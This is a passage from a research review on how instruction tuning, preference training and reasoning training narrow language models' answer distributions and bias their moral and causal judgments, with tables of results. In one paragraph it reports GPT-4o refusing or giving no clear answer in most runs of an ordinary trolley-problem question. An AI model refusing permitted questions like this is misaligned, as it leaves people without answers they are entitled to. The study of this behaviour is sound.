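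Raising the temperature can't fix this. Sampling at temperature T divides the gap between the model's scores for two answers by T. GPT-4o's gap reached 14 on some of these tasks, which gives odds of e^(14/T) to 1. A 70/30 split has odds of 7 to 3, which requires T = 14 / ln(7/3) ≈ 16.5. OpenAI allows a temperature of at most 2, at which the odds are still about 1,100 to 1.

Jang and colleagues then compared three matched pairs on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, an even choice among five options, and two uneven choices among five. The table gives the average total variation distance from the target, where 0 is a perfect match.

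| | Base | Tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

(They calculated the differences before rounding.) Tuning made all three model families worse on average, but on the 70/30 choice tuned Llama missed the target by 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

The base models are unreliable samplers too. Each missed both of the uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. A model that ignored the instructions and picked evenly among the options would hit two of the targets exactly and miss the others by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Its average miss would be 0.18, slightly better than any of the base models. The base models weren't simply picking evenly, since Mistral's came within 0.03 of the 70/30 target. But their average scores make it unlikely that base models faithfully sample any requested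 distribution and lose that ability through tuning.

What the experiment does establish is that the concentration grows with post-training. Ai2 has released its OLMo-2 model at every stage, and the distance from the target rose at each one:

| OLMo-2 stage | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

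Each stage builds on the one before, so the figures show where the distance grew but not what DPO would have done to an untuned model. Further training doesn't always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba had trained further on code and other ordinary text had a distance of 0.168, slightly smaller than the base model's. Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning by scaling the change it made to a model's parameters down or up. OLMo-2's distance was 0.317 with the full change from instruction tuning and 0.410 with a change 25% larger.

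### Does this hold for intention, cause and blame?

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of human and model response distributions on a topic close to blame. It uses 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 verdicts from commenters, about 32 per dilemma. Ten tuned models judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and the researchers compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts between models and people.

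GPT models were closest to people, with an average difference of 0.25, followed by Claude models with 0.28. All the models did well where commenters nearly all agreed, and worse as disagreement grew. Where commenters were almost evenly split, the GPT models' difference reached 0.34, which corresponds to giving one verdict about 84% of the time. Some of this difference is noise, since two random samples of 32 people from an evenly divided population would typically differ by about 0.10, but most of it remains. The models usually answered "acceptable".

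The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values in their reasons, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine values were on both lists, so the models' reasons included much the same popular values as people's but left out most of the rarer ones.

Reddit commenters choose which posts to answer and can read one another's verdicts, so their disagreement may not match the public's. The commenters also judged the original posts, while the models read versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to disguise their origin. Finally, "acceptable" is a judgment about wrongness rather than blame.

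Russo and colleagues tested only tuned models, as did Almeida and colleagues, so neither study shows that tuning narrowed the models' judgments. The matched pairs show an effect of tuning, but on other kinds of question. To apply that result here, we have to assume that whatever concentrates a model's probability on one survey answer or one side of a coin also does so when the model judges the chairman.

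The effect could plausibly carry over to judgments of intention. A yes-or-no question about intention has only a few permitted answers, like a survey question, and the concentration appeared in every family that Jang and colleagues compared. On MoCa's causal stories, text-davinci-003's probabilities were further from people's than those of text-davinci-002, which had not had preference training. But judging a story is different from following an instruction to be random, and a model may fail to be random without being overconfident about stories. The size of the effect is even less likely to carry over, so the 0.34 gap on coin flips and five-way choices is not an estimate of how much tuning narrows judgments about Billy.

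The base model's wider spread also doesn't necessarily match how much people disagree. In Raimondi and colleagues' experiment, the base models' ratings of intention varied about as much as ratings picked at random. If tuning narrows ratings like those, it may remove noise along with any real reflection of disagreement. A fair test would use stories that divide people to different degrees and check whether each model's answers vary more on the stories that divide people more.

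### Asking the model how people would answer

A model that can't produce varied answers may still be able to report that people's answers vary. Jang and colleagues asked for the distribution in a single response, with a percentage for each option. On the tasks with stated probabilities, GPT-4o's average distance from the target fell from about 0.5 to 0.03. None of seven other changes to the prompt, including examples and step-by-step reasoning, brought it below 0.43. The improvement isn't very impressive, though, since the model only had to repeat numbers from its prompt.

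Survey questions are a better test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. On 100 Pew questions, when GPT-4o stated the distribution of answers directly, its distance from the public's distribution was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 imaginary respondents and those answers were combined. The stated distributions were closer even on the 25 questions where they were least accurate (0.34 against 0.49). Stating the distribution also worked better for three open models on a smaller set of questions.

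This is probably the best available method for estimating a split in opinion, but it gives the model's prediction about people, not its own judgment. The model may also be recalling published results, so anyone using the method for vignettes should first test it on new ones.

### Personas and varied prompts

Researchers often try to restore variation by telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree, but the results are mostly disappointing. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought*, GPT-3.5 answered as 982 random personas, all of which said it was impermissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people, although 17% of real participants thought it permissible. Santurkar and colleagues found that describing a group usually brought a model's answers somewhat closer to that group's, but every model still represented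 some groups better than others. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, using personas did slightly worse than asking a GPT model without one.

To test whether their choice of personas explained the gap, Jang and colleagues replaced the random personas with descriptions of real people who had answered each Pew question. GPT-4o's distance from the public was still 0.48. When they asked the same persona the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases.

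Personas can't reproduce the full range of human answers if the model gives each one the most likely answer for someone of that description. Suppose 60% of people in every age group, party and religion say that Billy caused the horse to break. The model will then say "yes" for every persona, and its answers won't reflect the 40% who disagree. Personas can reproduce disagreement *between* groups, but much disagreement is between people who fit the same short description.

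Varying the prompt helps somewhat more. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and rephrased the question from one persona to the next, the distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68), so the added variation wasn't just noise. But an answer that changes with the order of the options doesn't reflect real disagreement, so the method can improve the aggregate result without making any single simulated answer more believable.

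Combining different models brought them slightly closer to people on the Reddit dilemmas than any single model, with a difference of 0.22 instead of 0.25. Russo and colleagues did much better, improving alignment with people by 64.3%. They gave the model a set of values to reason from, drawn at random according to how often people cite each value on that topic. This method requires a large collection of human explanations, so it is more useful for extending human data than for replacing it.

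### Training for the whole distribution

Suh and colleagues trained models to predict what share of a group would choose each answer, using 3,229 Pew questions and 22 groups. Training penalised a model most for giving a low probability to an answer that many people had chosen. On new Pew questions, the distance between the model's predictions and people's answers fell from 0.173 to 0.106 for base Llama-2-7B and from 0.308 to 0.109 for the chat version. A modest amount of this training almost undid the effect of post-training on the chat model's answers. The chat model recovered less well on questions from a different survey, where its distance was 0.148 and the base model's was 0.121.

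The training target mattered a great deal. Training the base model to predict just each group's most popular answer reduced its distance on the Pew questions only to 0.163. The trained models also worked for groups they hadn't seen in training, such as people over 65, so they had learned more than the results they were trained on. Even so, they remained about three times as far from the public as a resampled group of respondents.

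Using this method for vignettes would require far more human data. MoCa has only 25 answers per story, so its estimate of the share of people who give a particular answer can easily be off by 20 percentage points. *Who Gets the Kidney?* trained models on a small number of human decisions. The models' choices moved closer to people's and they expressed indecision more often, but they still weren't undecided in the same cases as people.

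Another approach changes training from the start. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Their method labels each document in the initial training text with details such as its topic and entities, and the model learns to produce a label before the text. Instruction tuning then trains the model to write good responses for given labels, but doesn't train its choice of labels. The tuned model therefore still picks labels as varied as a base model's, while writing responses as skilfully as other tuned models.

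This method reduced the loss of diversity by up to a factor of six compared with ordinary instruction tuning, and a model with 2.5 billion parameters recovered about 85% of the lost variety in its stories. But variety in stories differs from disagreement about blame. A hundred essays on the chairman could mention different laws, rivers and species and all reach the same verdict. The method might help preserve disagreement if the labels included verdicts, but Springer and colleagues studied open-ended writing and did not test this.

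### When should a model's answers be spread out?

Anyone using a model in place of human participants needs its answers to vary as much as people's do. If 90% of people blame the chairman for one decision and 55% for another, a model that gives the "blame" answer on every run for both will show no difference between them. Researchers planning an experiment would then expect no effect where there is a large one. They might also see a small human tendency exaggerated into complete agreement, as in the chatbots' unanimous answers about the chairman.

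Chatbots that give advice, however, have good reason to describe disagreement but not to sample from it. Russo and colleagues argue that people most need moral advice on dilemmas that divide opinion, and that hearing several views helps them. If opinion is split 70 to 30 and a chatbot draws its verdict at random in that proportion, three users in ten will hear the minority view, the rest will hear the majority view, and none will learn that people disagree. The chatbot would serve every user better by saying that most people would blame them and explaining why some wouldn't, and it could give the same reply on every run.

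Santurkar and colleagues also warn developers against aiming to match public opinion, since that could mean copying the public's prejudices. Sampling would be worse for decisions about who gets a kidney, because two patients in the same position could get different answers by luck. People who disagree about such cases need to argue openly about the rule, and neither a random draw nor a silent majority vote lets them do that.

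Some questions about a story have a right answer. The vice-president tells the chairman that the program will harm the environment, so the chairman knew. If a few participants say he didn't, they probably misread the story, and there is no reason for a model to reproduce their error unless someone wants to simulate careless readers. What Lisa knew about the curtains is less certain, but that is uncertainty about a fact rather than disagreement about standards. A model can express that uncertainty by saying that she probably didn't know, which is more useful than saying "no" on most runs and "yes" on the rest.

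## Which part of training produces the changes?

Tuned models often give the same answer on nearly every run, even to questions that divide people. A short calculation shows that preference training can produce this near-unanimity even if no rater wants it. Finding out why a model gives one answer rather than another is harder and requires experiments that vary the base model, the tuning data or the stage of training.

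### How a 70% preference becomes near-unanimity

RLHF adjusts a model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. If training succeeds completely, the probability of each answer is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where

- *y* is a possible answer, such as "intentional"
- *p₀(y)* is the probability that the starting model (usually an instruction-tuned one) gives that answer
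- *r(y)* is the answer's reward, meaning the reward model's score for it
- *β* is the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the model move far from its starting point
- *p(y)* is the probability that the tuned model gives the answer.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": one calculates the right-hand side for every answer and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, relies on a correspondence between rewards and the models optimal for them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that solving the formula for the reward gives β × ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels the constant, so DPO needs only pairs of answers.

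Suppose 70% of raters prefer "intentional" to "not intentional". Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). For these raters, the reward gap is therefore ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.847. Training multiplies the starting odds of "intentional" by exp(0.847 / β), which is 7/3 when β is 1 and (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 when β is 0.1. The table shows how often the tuned model then outputs "intentional".

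| β | Starting model says it 50% of the time | Starting model says it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.92% |

The tuned model matches the raters only in the top left cell. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that whenever there are two answers, the model's shares match the raters' only if β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split. The mismatch remains even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. They call the almost complete disappearance of a minority's answer *preference collapse*.

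Researchers disagree about the cause. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, because it carries over the starting model's leanings. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to reward maximisation and treats the penalty as limiting it. The table suggests each explanation is right about a different case. With β at 1 and a starting model that already favours one answer, the whole error comes from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the starting model hardly matters, and the reward makes one answer nearly certain. Better optimisation wouldn't help in either case, since the optimum itself is lopsided. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* likewise finds that a weak penalty tends to produce a training target concentrated on few answers.

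An experiment by Xiao and colleagues gives some support for this. They replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over natural-sounding answers. The divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, a smaller Meta model. The training objective therefore causes part of the mismatch, but more than half of it remained in both models.

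How consistently the model gives one answer also depends on how strongly raters prefer it. If they prefer "intentional" by only 51 to 49, a model that was evenly split before tuning with β at 0.1 will give that answer about 60% of the time. If they prefer it by 54 to 46, the model will give it about 83% of the time, which is close to how often GPT models gave the same verdict on the Reddit dilemmas that divided people most. OpenAI hasn't published the values needed to check whether this explains the GPT models' consistency.

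The formula explains why a model might turn a modest preference into near-unanimity, but not where the preference comes from. If the reward slightly favoured "not intentional", the same training would make the model answer almost every time that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally. Few raters will have compared answers about the chairman, so the reward model's score for such an answer is extrapolated from comparisons on other subjects. Written principles also enter the formula through *r*. A principle against excusing harm could raise the score of "intentional", while one against accusing people without evidence could lower it.

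### Narrowing that starts before preference training

The formula doesn't cover instruction tuning, which can also narrow a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Ai2's Olmo 3 through three lines of post-training from the same base model. The *Think* line trains the model to reason at length before it answers, and the *Instruct* line trains it to answer directly. Both go through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The *RL-Zero* line applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

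The experimenters generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, stories and contested topics. They measured how much the responses differed in meaning, leaving out the reasoning text. The table gives each training stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
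| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 |

RL-Zero models kept 93% on average, so most of the loss in the Think line happened before preference training began. In OLMo-2, by contrast, the distance from a requested distribution grew about as much with DPO as with instruction tuning.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to their training data. Think's instruction tuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's drew on more sources. If the examples resemble each other, the model's answers will too. This requires neither a reward nor β. If both teacher models always answer that the chairman acted intentionally, a model trained on their answers can learn to do the same, even if nobody rated an answer about him.

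The two lines aren't a clean comparison, because Instruct's instruction tuning started from the already narrowed Think model. It recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that model had lost, so Instruct's −38 is the net result of two rounds of training. The recovery also shows that later training on broader data can partly reverse the narrowing.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. When the experimenters counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Judgments of blame have no agreed set of correct answers, so researchers can't separate lost mistakes from other lost diversity in them.

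Diversity of meaning also differs from diversity of verdicts. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its diversity, yet an automatic test still found more contradiction than agreement between its answers. Instruct's answers contradicted one another less. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of positions or incoherence. For vignettes, counting the verdicts directly would be better.

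### Do biases follow the base model or the tuning data?

Studies of reasoning biases give the best evidence on where the direction of a model's answers comes from. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base and tuned models on several well-known human biases. One is the *certainty effect*. People tend to choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, even though both probabilities are just a quarter of those in the first choice. Another is *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, people often accept the invalid argument that some diamonds are transparent because all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent.

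The experimenters scored each bias by how much more often a model picked a given answer when the bias-inducing element was present. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the maximum bias in the same direction as humans. They scored belief bias separately for valid and invalid arguments.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias (valid) | Belief bias (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
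| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score is higher in the tuned models. Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct had only instruction tuning, so preference training isn't necessary for the change. The further rise from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 suggests that preference training can add to the change. The results were less consistent for a third bias, the *decoy effect*, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Tuning moved some of these scores in the human direction and others away from it.

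In the decoy tests, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, so it wasn't following the question. Itzhak and colleagues therefore showed the base models a few unrelated examples, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to teach them the format without hinting at an answer. Most scores stayed low. The exception was base Mistral, whose certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31. That is about the same as the tuned version's score without examples, so in this case learning the format had as large an effect as instruction tuning.

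Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a more direct test in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They finetuned each model on the dataset it is normally paired with and, separately, on the other one. They repeated each of the four combinations with three *random seeds*, which change such things as the order of the training examples, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

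Models that shared a base model had more similar overall patterns of bias than models that shared tuning data. The direction of two biases also largely followed the base model. After its usual tuning, OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and −0.32 on belief bias for valid arguments, while tuned T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50. When the experimenters swapped the tuning data, the scores stayed negative for most OLMo models and positive for most T5 models.

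In Itzhak and colleagues' results, the base model matters more than the tuning data, but most of the variation between models follows neither. From the distances they report, models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. The figure was 4% for models with the same tuning data and 1% for random groupings. Itzhak and colleagues therefore go further than their numbers support when they conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments.

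"Pretraining" is also a broad label, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data. The replication with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B reduces this concern, because those two models are much more alike in design and their biases again grouped by base model.

Chance in training also had a noticeable effect. With the same base model and data, some random seeds produced almost no bias, while others produced a good deal. Averages over three seeds correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the released tuned models, although this may be partly because the experimenters' training method used less compute. Raimondi and colleagues tested only one tuned model in each of their six matched pairs, so chance could explain part of the difference between, say, Llama's side-effect gap and Gemma's.

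### Chat data and data on human choices

Both instruction sets in the swapping experiment teach a model to be a good assistant or to do language tasks. A comparison with very different tuning data suggests that tuning plays a larger role. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, tested three versions of Llama 3.1 on moral dilemmas: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat model strongly favoured inaction over action and "no" over "yes", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. The base model and Centaur showed neither bias.

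The base model may just have answered at random, so Centaur is a more informative comparison. Tuning taught it to answer experimenters' questions without making it favour "no". Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, quotes Maier as blaming training towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. That explanation fits the results, but the comparison can't separate the effect of those preferences from the effect of the chat examples. The models were also choosing what to do, and a model could be cautious in those choices without being cautious in judging what others intended.

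A bias towards "no" could still distort answers to vignettes. If an experimenter asks whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, a model that favours the word "no" will appear to attribute intention less readily than it does. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated possible sources of this bias in ten recent models by independently varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 towards "no". The word itself accounted for −0.70 and the position of the options for −0.21.

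Asking the question both ways, the usual precaution, misses one kind of bias. GPT-5.6-Luna was nearly neutral on that test (−0.08), but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", it showed a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question, such as "approve" when asked whether it approved and "oppose" when asked whether it opposed. Huang tested no base models, so the results don't show whether these biases come from tuning. But a study of matched pairs that uses a single yes-or-no wording could mistake a change in any of these biases for a change in how the model judges intention.

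### What training a model to reason adds

In reinforcement learning on maths or code, the reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If training never rewards one verdict on the chairman over another, *r* is the same for both, and under the formula the model gives each verdict as often as it did before training. This roughly matches RL-Zero's results. Its models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity on average, though the programming version kept somewhat less than the others.

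Narrowing is more likely on the tasks that training does reward. The formula preserves the proportions among equally correct answers, but a real network may be unable to match it exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty then pushes the network to concentrate on fewer and fewer of the correct answers. On a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning reduced the diversity of Olmo 3's Instruct line by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

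Another reason models trained to reason can still give a narrow range of answers is that developers often start by training them on other models' reasoning. The Think line lost most of its diversity this way. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, their accuracy fell on hard problems, but their answers became no more varied. The narrowing therefore came from what the models had learned, not from reasoning before an answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses a similar design, comparing each of five models with and without reasoning on 100 moral scenarios. This comparison measures the effect of reasoning at the time of the answer, but not what reasoning training has already done to the model.

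Reasoning models sometimes give different moral answers from ordinary chat models, though refusals can exaggerate the difference. Himmelreich (2026) re-examined a report that reasoning makes OpenAI's models more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* When asked "Should I pull the lever?" in the trolley problem, GPT-4o answered yes in only 14% of runs, far less often than the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini. But it refused or gave no clear answer in most of its other runs. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes in 99% of runs.

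A difference remained on the footbridge version, in which one has to push a man to his death to save the others. When the prompt described the scenario in full, o3-mini said yes on 71% of runs and o3 on 43%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. However, the reasoning models' answers varied a great deal with the wording, and the four models may differ in much more than whether they were trained to reason.

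The kind of post-training may also affect how normative a model is. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned versions of Olmo 3 on what a person should do and what people would do. The gap between the two answers depended on the combination of post-training type and model size. The study suggests that post-training may add a prescriptive bias, but it didn't include the base model, so it can't show how much of that bias was already there.

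*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined the justifications models give for their moral choices. Overall, reasoning-tuned models did not score significantly higher for moral maturity than models with ordinary RLHF (p = .065), but among large models they scored higher. Some models gave mature-sounding justifications for choices that scored much lower. An experimenter who grades only a model's explanation of why the chairman is to blame could therefore find an effect of training that doesn't appear in the model's verdict.

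The closest evidence on causal judgment is that DeepSeek's reasoning model agreed with the majority less often than the chat model made from the same base. Together, these results don't show a consistent effect of reasoning training on moral or causal judgment.

### Three accounts of where the pattern comes from

Tuning might create the pattern in a model's judgments, or it might bring out something that pretraining planted. It might also do no more than make the model answer the question, so that a judgment the base model was already making becomes visible. For the side-effect effect, the accounts make different predictions:

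| If tuning … | A base model that demonstrably follows the story will … | Changing the tuning data will … |
|---|---|---|
| creates the pattern | rate harm and help as equally intentional | change or remove the gap |
| brings out what pretraining planted | show a gap, but a smaller one than after tuning | change the gap's size more than its direction |
| only makes the model answer | show as large a gap as after tuning | make no difference, provided the model learns to answer |

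Tuning can create new behaviour. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Away from Collapse* that banning commas or a common word such as "the" made tuned models give much less thorough answers, while base models showed no systematic decline. They could also predict the length of a tuned model's response from its internal activity before the response began, which they couldn't do with base models. But this behaviour concerns how a model writes, which is mostly what tuning teaches. It would be more surprising if a few million examples about other subjects taught a model an asymmetry between harm and help that it hadn't learned from its initial training text.

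The swapping experiment also counts against the idea that tuning creates the biases from nothing, because two biases mostly kept their direction when the data changed. Research on internal activity supports the same conclusion, since it finds that base models already distinguish stories about harm from other stories. Yet base OLMo scored 0.00 and 0.04 on the two biases that turned negative after tuning, so any tendency it had from pretraining could not have been predicted from its answers.

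The idea that tuning only teaches a model to answer, without changing its judgments, fits base Mistral's certainty effect, which worked examples alone raised to the tuned level. It fits the other base models poorly, because their scores stayed low even when they saw examples of the format. It also can't explain why Llama 3.1's chat version favoured "no" and Centaur didn't, since both had learned to answer. Two rounds of tuning that differed only in their random seed produced different judgments, which we wouldn't expect if tuning merely revealed fixed ones.

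The second account is therefore the most plausible for these biases, with the addition that tuning can greatly amplify existing leanings. Under the formula, a slight lean shared by the starting model and the raters can become a strong one. Suppose a starting model says "intentional" 55% of the time for harm and 45% for help, and raters lean the same way by the same amounts. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds for harm by (55/45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 and divides the odds for help by the same factor. The tuned model then says "intentional" about 90% of the time for harm and 10% for help.

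If the reward favours "intentional" equally in both stories, training multiplies both odds by the same number, and the ratio between them stays the same. In the example, the ratio rose from about 1.5 to more than 80, which could only happen because the reward treated harm and help differently. An experimenter could calculate this ratio for real vignettes, using a model's yes-or-no probabilities from before and after preference training. A large increase would be evidence that the training signal distinguished harm from help, though the ratio could also rise if the model had been ignoring some of the questions before preference training.

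It is uncertain whether the conclusion carries over from gambles and syllogisms to the chairman story. The base models' flat ratings of intention fit all three accounts, and layer patching can't distinguish between them either. Control questions would help, as would worked examples on unrelated subjects, which give a base model a fair chance to follow the stories.

Olmo 3 makes a further test easy, because Ai2 has released the base model and the later stages of all three lines. One RL-Zero model has learned to solve maths problems without any instruction tuning or preference training. If it followed the stories and showed a side-effect gap as large as the Instruct model's, human preferences about how a chatbot should talk couldn't have produced the gap. If the gap appeared only after instruction tuning or DPO, the next step would be to swap the data at that stage and repeat the training with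 several seeds.
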